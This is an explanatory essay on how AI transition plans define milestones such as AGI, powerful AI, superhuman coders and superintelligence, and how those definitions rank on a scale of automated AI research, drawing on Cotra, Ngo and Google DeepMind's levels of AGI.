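# What AI transition plans mean by their milestones, and how the milestones rank on a common capability scale

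## The plans and the milestones they name

AI companies, forecasters and campaign groups have published plans and warnings about the arrival of very capable AI. Most focus on a milestone, a named level of AI capability tied to a forecast, goal, warning or ban. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Some milestones are narrower, such as an AI system that could replace a company's programmers. The highest is superintelligence, which means AI well beyond human ability.

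OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an "automated AI researcher". In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's earlier date means it was more bullish only if powerful AI is at least as hard to build as an automated AI researcher. So before comparing the forecasts, we need to use the definitions to work out which milestone requires more capability.

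### Who wrote the plans

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI and proposed "powerful AI" instead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on how much good AI could do. On March 6, 2025, Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025), and the company's summary of them contains a shorter version of the definition. Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of AI. Axios called it a sequel to the earlier essay in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) followed with proposals for regulation.

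*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that tells a story, with dates, of how the following few years might go. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and later the rest of its research.

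Two of the sources come from OpenAI. Its 2018 charter sets out the company's mission, which centers on AGI. The other source is a pair of research goals. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the intern goal.

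Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the levels of AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023; revised September 2025). The paper sorts AI systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

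The campaigns against superintelligence have no single author. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published one of the main texts, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely.

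| Milestone | Where it appears | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern, automated AI researcher | OpenAI's research goals | Company goals with deadlines |
| Superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher | *AI 2027* | Forecast |
| AGI | OpenAI's charter | Mission statement |
| Levels of AGI | Morris and colleagues | Classification of AI systems |
| Powerful AI | Amodei's essays, Anthropic's submission | Starting point for predictions, warnings and policy advice |
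| Superintelligence | Campaign statements | Proposed ban |

### What each milestone is for

Morris and colleagues point out that AGI serves as a goal for researchers, a prediction about where AI is heading, and, for some people, a marker of the point where extreme risks begin. A definition that suits one use may work poorly for another.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and his co-authors complain that claims about the future are often too vague, and they want people to be able to check years later who was right. This requires milestones that either have or have not happened. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a detailed statement is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people a hypothesis to work through. One of the group's specific milestones is the superhuman coder, which they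 tie to the best engineer at an AGI company. Outsiders might hear of it late, because it would happen inside a company.

A company goal needs a deadline and a test that the company can apply to its own systems, but it doesn't need to convince anyone else. OpenAI set the intern goal, took the measurements and reported that it had succeeded by those measurements. That is normal for an internal target, though it gives outsiders less evidence than a test they could run themselves.

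Some vagueness suits a mission statement, which has to last for years and cover unplanned work, but one of the charter's promises depends on the definition of AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can tell whether that condition holds without knowing what counts as AGI. Altman seems to have become less committed to a sharp threshold for AGI. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission without the charter's definition.

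A scale for classifying AI systems needs a place for every system, including weak ones. A single threshold would be of little use for this, since nearly every system would fall on the same side of it for years. Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the standard levels of driving automation, and suggest that developers record in a model's documentation how its performance varies across tasks.

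Amodei's definition of powerful AI has served several purposes. In 2024, Amodei described what might happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In January 2026, Amodei used the term for the level of AI that raises what he calls civilizational concerns. Anthropic's submission used it as a reason for the US government to act, for example by tightening controls on chip exports and building 50 gigawatts of dedicated power by 2027. A vivid description is enough for these purposes. But the rules Amodei proposes would require safety testing for models above a threshold of computing power rather than for "powerful AI", presumably because a regulator can measure computing power.

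A ban has to define its milestone more carefully than other plans do, because people may end up in court over what it covers. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions, distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. In a statute, the definition determines what the law covers, and courts in many jurisdictions read a term by its ordinary meaning, which may not be what the experts had in mind. Definitions also go out of date. The review gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. A ban on superintelligence also has to describe a system that does not exist yet well enough to stop people before they build it. Campaigners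 can leave that definition to the legislators who write the ban.

### Terms the definitions share

Many of the milestones assume an *AI agent*, which here means a system that pursues a task through a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition and noted that even leading companies emphasize different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes language models that direct their own process and use of tools. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions, including autonomy, so two systems that both count as agents may need very different amounts of human help.

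*Compute* is the computing power, measured in arithmetic operations, that developers use to train AI systems, run them and try out new ideas. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seventy times as many as GPT-3. AI systems improve when developers use more compute or find better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute. *AI 2027* attributes about half of recent progress to algorithms. The distinction matters for milestones about automated research because AI systems that do research can work on algorithms directly, whereas more compute requires chips, buildings and electricity.

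*AI research*, which many sources call AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable. OpenAI, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI, divides it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. Two broader categories are more useful for comparing milestones. The first is choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, a skill that researchers call *research taste*. The second is carrying out the experiments, largely by writing and running code.

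The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, models coding and research taste separately because AI systems may master them at different times. Automated coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. In the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain's system of January 2027 is almost as good as the top human experts at engineering experiments, but its research taste only matches that of the company's 25th-percentile scientist. OpenAI described a comparable imbalance in its own agents in September 2026. They wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still set the research priorities.

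Definitions also differ on whether they include *physical work*. Early ideas of machine intelligence did. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Handling objects turned out to be very hard for machines. Common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. They came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical. They think physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

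*Remote work* is the part of human work that a person can do through a computer, including directing physical work. The powerful AI that Amodei describes has no body, but it has the text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access of someone working virtually, and could use these to order materials, direct experiments or control laboratory equipment. A biologist who designs an experiment and sends instructions to a technician is doing remote work, but the technician who handles the samples is not, so an AI system could in principle run a laboratory and still be unable to replace everyone in it.

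### How wording moved a forecast by 69 years

A 2023 survey shows how much a milestone's wording can change its predicted date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey used two descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything. 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member.

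Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. (People often quote these years as medians, but they are the points where the averaged curve crosses 50%, not the middle answers.)

The gap is surprising because occupations seem to consist of tasks. If machines can beat people at every task, they should be able to do every job, so the date for occupations ought to be the same or earlier. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the result is not limited to one sample.

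Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Working through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work, or may have been thinking of actual adoption despite the instruction not to.

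Physical work probably cannot explain the whole gap. In the same survey, respondents expected AI to be capable of wiring a new house within about 17 years, well before 2116. When they named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work. The question format also had a large effect on the answers. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

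These dates are outdated as forecasts. The researchers answered in the fall of 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and their combined date for all tasks was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited the two dates as a sign that most experts had not thought much about forecasting AGI. That reading seems fair, and it makes both 2047 and 2116 poor guides to timing.

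## How two milestones can be compared

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote in 2026 that people's definitions of AGI look similar until someone presses them for details. They differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at every task or only at cognitive ones. Toner thinks these differences mattered less when people could imagine AI developing smoothly, from preschooler to PhD graduate, because AI would then meet all the definitions at about the same time. AI capabilities have turned out to be *jagged*, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so AI could meet one definition long before it meets another that looks similar.

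### Five questions for any definition

Five questions reveal most of the differences between two milestones. How wide a range of tasks must the system handle? Do they include physical work? Which people must it match or beat? How much must it do without human help? How many copies must run, how fast and at what cost? The answers make up a definition's *feature profile*. The effect of each answer is easiest to see by comparing two definitions that differ in little or nothing else.

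Two milestones can set the same standard of performance and differ only in breadth, as do two of the levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table, which lists AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and the chess program Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Each outperforms everyone at one task. A system that outperformed everyone across a wide range of tasks would be "Artificial Superintelligence". A milestone's breadth can fall anywhere between one task and all tasks, and phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" don't specify exactly where. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, complained in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people can easily read such phrases in very different ways.

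Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems and machinery could keep growing in number even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggested a weaker milestone in which about a thousand people do unskilled physical labor, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. The AI does the skilled thinking at both milestones, but only full self-sufficiency requires machines to do all the manual work. Lee thought a similar arrangement with tens of millions of people would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them.

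Changing only the group of humans an AI is compared with can also change a milestone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes two of the levels from Morris and colleagues. "Competent" means performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and "Expert" means performing at the 90th. Many definitions are less specific. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no clear reference point because people differ so much in education, experience and access to tools.

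On autonomy, OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, use a similar definition but emphasize task performance rather than the independent pursuit of goals. An AI system that did excellent work but needed a person to hand it each task could meet RAND's definition and fail OpenAI's. (The match isn't perfect, because RAND's systems only have to equal people, while OpenAI's have to outperform them.)

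Two definitions of the same milestone can differ in the resources they allow a system to use. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is a system at least as good as the best human experts in practically every field of cognitive work. RAND's version, by Sarma and colleagues, can automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources". Cotra's version, in her Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, must beat the leading expert in any field while using a comparable amount of time and money. A system that needed a billion dollars of computing to do a week of a physicist's work could meet RAND's definition but not Cotra's.

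Some definitions have no feature profile because they describe an effect rather than a capability. "Transformative AI", for example, originally meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Whether that happens depends partly on what people do with the AI.

### Ranking by definition and by expectation

One milestone ranks above another *by definition* if any system that meets it must also meet the other. For example, a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a set of tasks is also above the 50th percentile on those tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a more useful example in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). If cost is no obstacle, top-expert-dominating AI can fully automate AI research, since AI research is one of the fields in which it must match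 the experts. The reverse does not hold, because an AI system might do all the research and still be worse than people at something else, such as interpreting what it sees.

A milestone ranks above another *by expectation* if people expect it to come later but their definitions don't require it to. Cotra expects AI systems to take over AI research before they can make their own chips and run their own power plants. That seems likely, but robots could in principle learn to maintain a chip factory while people were still doing the AI research. New evidence could reverse this ranking, but not a ranking by definition.

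Ranking milestones by their definitions gives only a *partial order*, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. Milestone A ranks above milestone B if A requires at least as much as B on all five questions and more on at least one. If each requires more on a different question, neither ranks above the other. For example, AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any human, while a "Competent" AGI has to match the median skilled adult across most tasks. Neither achievement implies the other, so which is more advanced depends on whether performance or breadth matters more.

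A broader definition ranks above a narrower one only if its tasks include all of the narrower one's. A definition that covers *most* cognitive tasks could leave out AI research, so it does not necessarily rank above one that covers only AI research.

Better measurement alone would not turn the partial order of milestones into a complete one. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes giving an AI system a separate score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. To combine these scores into a single number, someone has to choose a rule. A complete ranking of milestones would likewise require deciding how much breadth counts relative to skill, or autonomy relative to cost, and a company looking for customers would decide differently from a government worried about cyberattacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that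 the competing definitions of AGI are not imprecise readings of one underlying quantity.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Milestones can still be compared on one feature that most of them share. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposed three thresholds for the automation of a field, based on what would happen if its human workers disappeared. Until now, output in every major sector would have fallen to zero without them. Farmers have far better machines than a thousand years ago, but a combine harvester does nothing if nobody operates it.

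A field reaches *adequacy* when machines can first produce something in it without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the humans. People may still be better at many important parts of the work at that point, so dismissing them could do a lot of damage. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed it up. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person who teams up with a chess program adds nothing and costs money.

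Very useful machines can still fall short of adequacy. Cotra estimates that farm yields would drop by well over 90% without modern machinery, but by 100% without people. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of research progress a year with its staff and AI systems together, and would make 40 with the staff alone. Its position on the capability scale depends on how much the AI systems could do alone.

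| Progress without humans | Effect of removing the humans | Effect of removing the AI | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lose 100 | Lose 60 | Below adequacy |
| 5 | Lose 95 | Lose 60 | Adequacy |
| 60 | Lose 40 | Lose 60 | Parity |
| 110 | Gain 10 | Lose 60 | Supremacy |

In the top row, AI makes the company two and a half times as fast as its staff would be alone, but research stops when they leave. With 5 units, the company has reached adequacy, though no sensible manager would run it that way. With 60, the AI systems matter more than the staff, who still contribute a lot. With 110, the staff are slowing research down.

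Parity always implies adequacy, because AI systems that make more progress than the staff must make some progress. Supremacy implies parity as long as the AI systems are helping at all. These rankings follow from the definitions, so the thresholds form a scale with four positions: below adequacy, adequacy, parity and supremacy.

Cotra used a different test in the earlier Planned Obsolescence predictions. AI research counted as nearly fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The company in the example would need to make more than 75 units without those staff, so 60 would fail and 80 would pass. Cotra called the 25% figure arbitrary and later described the test as somewhat harder than parity.

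The 25% test is harder to meet than parity in the example, but the definitions don't guarantee this. Suppose a company makes 100 units, and its staff alone could make 90 and its AI systems alone could make 80. Dismissing the staff would slow the company by 20%, which passes the test. Losing the AI would slow it by only 10%, so it has not reached parity. This could happen only if the staff and the AI largely duplicated each other's work, which is unlikely, so the 25% test can still be expected to rank above parity.

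The result also depends on who is removed. The 25% test removes the technical staff of a single company, so the company's AI systems could still read papers by researchers elsewhere. Removing every researcher in the field would be a harsher test. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt defines parity by comparing dismissing the humans with going back to the AI of 2020, rather than to no AI. He uses "full automation" only when dismissing the humans would cause a slowdown of only about 5%.

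### AI research as the common scale

Cotra's thresholds could apply to farming, finance or medicine, but AI research is the best field for comparing transition plans because most plans refer to it or have implications for it. OpenAI's research goals and the main milestones of *AI 2027* are directly about AI research, and definitions that cover all cognitive work include it. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, every frontier AI laboratory has publicly named AI agents that build their own successors as a milestone on its roadmap.

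Several of the plans also treat automated research as the step that leads to the other milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs an interview podcast, that the companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems that could do all the research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no additional chips. The two main obstacles are that a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once and that training each new generation can take months. Forethought finds both serious but possibly surmountable, since better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past.

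*When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that some observers expect a rapid acceleration, while others see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, the distance from automated AI research to the broader milestones may be much greater than the companies hope. The scale would still be usable, because it depends on how much research ability each definition requires, not on what happens afterward.

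The thought experiment of removing people also avoids a problem with counting tasks. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post, considers measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can complete. As AI improves, it will clear the requests it can handle and leave the ones it can't, so the score will stay near zero however good the AI becomes. The same could happen with research staff. As AI takes over their coding, they will move to whatever it does badly, and a survey of their current tasks would make the AI look weak. Comparing total progress with and without the staff avoids this problem.

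There are two close alternatives to this scale. Cotra also applies the thresholds to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She thinks that production and research together will probably set the pace for other fields. But many of the plans leave out physical work, so there would be little to compare on a production scale. Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures how useful AI is to a company by how much faster its employees would have to work to give the same benefit. This does not translate directly into faster progress, because research depends on more than labor. The measure can distinguish among the many systems below adequacy, which Cotra's thresholds group together, but most milestone definitions do not mention a rate of acceleration.

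### What the scale leaves out

The research scale does not measure breadth. An AI system could reach supremacy in AI research and still be hopeless at negotiating a contract or diagnosing a patient. It would then have the same position on the scale as a system that was better than people at everything. The feature profile therefore has to go alongside the scale, to show that the two systems differ greatly in breadth.

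Some definitions have no clear place on the scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests to cover ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and reports that GPT-5 scored 57%. The definition doesn't require the ability to do AI research. Most well-educated adults couldn't run a frontier research program, though thousands of tireless copies of one might make some progress, so even a score of 100% would not settle whether AI had reached adequacy. The definition can still be compared with other milestones by its feature profile. The best expert in a field is a higher standard than a well-educated adult, so a system that matched the best experts across all ten areas would also meet this definition.

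The feature profile doesn't help with the most practical objection, which is that no company would dismiss its researchers to see what happened. Cotra concedes this in Planned Obsolescence about adequacy in particular. When AI systems can first barely do the research alone, handing it over to them would lose a company nearly all of its progress, so nobody will try it, and the threshold could pass unnoticed.

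Even if a company did try it, the result could be hard to interpret. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the necessary knowledge, such as the right settings for a particular machine, is in workers' heads. AI laboratories have this kind of knowledge too, so if research stalled after the staff left, the AI systems might lack ability, or they might just lack information that nobody had written down. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could recover the rest by trial and error. That may be right, but the outcome would then depend on how long the systems have to adapt, which the thresholds don't specify.

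Small versions of the experiment are possible. In early 2026, Greenblatt spent an hour or two on instructions and then left AI systems to work on several projects. He judged that, on a difficult AI research task, the AI made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week, and that its main weakness was finding good ideas and choosing between them. A person had still picked the problem and explained how to approach it. Removing the staff is therefore a good test for comparing definitions, which only requires knowing what would count, but deciding where a real AI system belongs takes indirect evidence.

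### Ngo's scale of working time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a different scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). An AI system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognize objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and do most tasks in office jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI has to develop new apps and review scientific papers, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or become proficient in a new field. Ngo thinks that a one-year AGI would be better than people at basically everything, since people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

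To include superhuman systems, Ngo adds the number of people a system must outperform. A *(t, n)-AGI* outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

This scale is useful because it covers weak systems as well as strong ones, and it specifies both a range of tasks and the humans to compare against. Ngo chose experts for the comparison because most people have so little experience of, say, coding or chess that beating them means little. Researchers can also measure working time, and METR's time horizons for AI systems rest on a similar idea.

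But Ngo's scale can't rank some narrow milestones. An AI system that could replace every AI researcher might not beat experts at most cognitive tasks of any given length, in which case it would have no value of *t*. This makes the scale unsuitable for comparing OpenAI's research goals or *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder with AGI. The scale also leaves out how much computing power the AI uses, because Ngo expects that a system able to do a task will usually be able to do it with a tiny share of the world's supply.

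Working time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Ngo's post, pointed out that a chess grandmaster can choose a strong move in a second by drawing on years of practice. Byrnes had once spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, would behave, and could then answer questions about it immediately. Ngo replied that the fair comparison was with all the time spent on the research. This is reasonable, but it means counting the time people spend learning. Another commenter noted that becoming a surgeon or mastering higher mathematics takes well over a year, which makes it doubtful that a one-year AGI could do everything.

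Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Byrnes expected an AI system to summarize an enormous book long before it could do a month of original research on lidar. In early 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, and he thought the true figure could be well over 100. Because these differences are so large, a single value of *t* depends heavily on which tasks are included in "most".

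In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo expected *t* to rise slowly and then speed up, partly because AI systems that had mastered all tasks that take about half an hour would automate large parts of AI research. If so, how quickly AI moves up Ngo's scale depends on how far it has advanced on the research scale.

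## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Ngo grades AI systems by how long their tasks take people. Morris and colleagues instead sort them into levels by the share of people they can outperform and the range of tasks they can handle. Google DeepMind has since built a safety plan around one of these levels, which makes that level a milestone.

### Performance and generality

The framework is a grid whose rows are six levels of performance, numbered 0 to 5. Its columns are for narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general systems, which handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". *Metacognitive* tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as noticing when one needs help. The examples below mostly date from 2023, when the paper first appeared.

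| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults" | Grammarly | None |
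| 4: Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults" | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | "outperforms 100% of humans" | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, its written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system at Level 2 is a Competent AGI, one at Level 3 is an Expert AGI, and so on. Morris and colleagues equate Level 5 in the general column with artificial superintelligence. This is a fairly low bar for the term, because a system slightly better than the best person at most cognitive tasks would qualify, even if a team of experts could still beat it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a Level 5 system might also have abilities no person has, such as communicating with animals, but they don't require such abilities.

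### The principles behind the levels

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from a review of nine earlier definitions. The most important one for the grid is that a definition should cover both generality and performance. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss a huge range of subjects in many languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to be reliably correct, and they classed those chatbots as Emerging AGI. They used levels because they also wanted to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

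Two more principles limit what a definition of AGI can require. It should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. It should also cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones.

The last two principles are about evidence. A system counts as an AGI once it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it, because laws and customs may delay deployment for reasons unrelated to ability. Tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even if other tasks are easier to score. These principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but add that it may be only Competent in practice because most users struggle to write good prompts.

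### Levels of autonomy

People can choose to give a very capable system little freedom, so Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | General AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | None needed; narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Emerging AGI |
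| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI system work as equals | Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The last column contains predictions, not requirements. Someone learning to drive may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are available, and a company could use an Exceptional AGI only as a tool. The highest level of autonomy also requires more than capability. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent behaves as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when needed.

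The levels of AGI do not require autonomy, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues nevertheless think the charter's definition best matches Exceptional AGI.

### A system that could be Expert or Emerging

Suppose an AI system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of cognitive tasks and at the 30th percentile on the rest. The framework sets a minimum performance for "most" tasks. If "most" means more than half, the system qualifies as an Expert AGI, which requires the 90th percentile, but not as Exceptional, which requires the 99th.

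But Morris and colleagues also discuss how much of a future AGI test a system would have to pass. They don't choose a figure, but they expect "a very high percentage", probably less than 100%. If the figure were 90%, the system would be only an Emerging AGI, like ChatGPT in 2023. It would not reach Competent because it is below the median on 40% of tasks.

The system is Expert if the rule requires 60% of tasks or less, and Emerging if it requires more. No required share makes it Competent.

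The stricter reading fits the framework's purpose better, since a system that is below par at 40% of cognitive work is not very general. Still, the paper's wording allows both readings. Morris and colleagues write that passing "the majority" of the test would be enough for practical purposes, but also that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule the system out.

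Even a fixed percentage would depend on how the tester divides work into tasks. If the tester split programming into twenty tasks and counted legal work as one, the test would favor a system good at programming.

### Exceptional AGI in DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from causing severe harm to humanity. It focuses on "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)", formerly called Virtuoso, according to a footnote. Morris and colleagues had written that many of the most extreme risks were likely to emerge at this level and at superintelligence.

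Shah and colleagues use "short timelines" to mean Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade. Because they consider such timelines plausible, they favor safety measures that developers could add to current training methods at short notice over research that might take many years to produce useful results.

It also indicates how far ahead the plan extends. The plan covers AI systems that do AI research in much the same way as people, and systems with moderately superhuman abilities. It leaves for later the risks of AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the new risks that superintelligence might bring. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps as compute and research effort grow, so they think researchers will have warning of these later risks. They do not assume the warning will come long in advance, because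 automated research could make progress much faster.

Google DeepMind decides when to add protections against misuse by testing its models for particular dangerous capabilities, not by checking whether they have reached Exceptional AGI. Different harms require different capabilities, and Shah and colleagues say that no single level marks where the risks begin. A model could be good enough at hacking to need protections while still far from Exceptional AGI.

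The forecasts that Shah and colleagues cite are also for milestones other than Exceptional AGI. Some are for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, and one is for a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from people. Others are for milestones that require machines to be cheaper than human workers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions differ. The range of dates is a reason to be uncertain about when advanced AI will arrive, but it is little evidence of when Exceptional AGI in particular will.

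The paper also uses "superintelligence" differently from Morris and colleagues. It adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree, which is well above the bar for Level 5. Shah and colleagues think automated researchers may make human researchers obsolete before anyone builds such a system. They hope that by then, AI systems whose goals are already safe will help make their successors safe.

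### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, is an author of both papers. He described a simpler set of milestones in a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. *Minimal AGI* can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Full AGI* can do everything human minds are capable of, including inventing new theories in physics and writing great symphonies. Legg describes superintelligence as general AI that is somehow far beyond human reach, but says every precise definition he has tried had serious problems.

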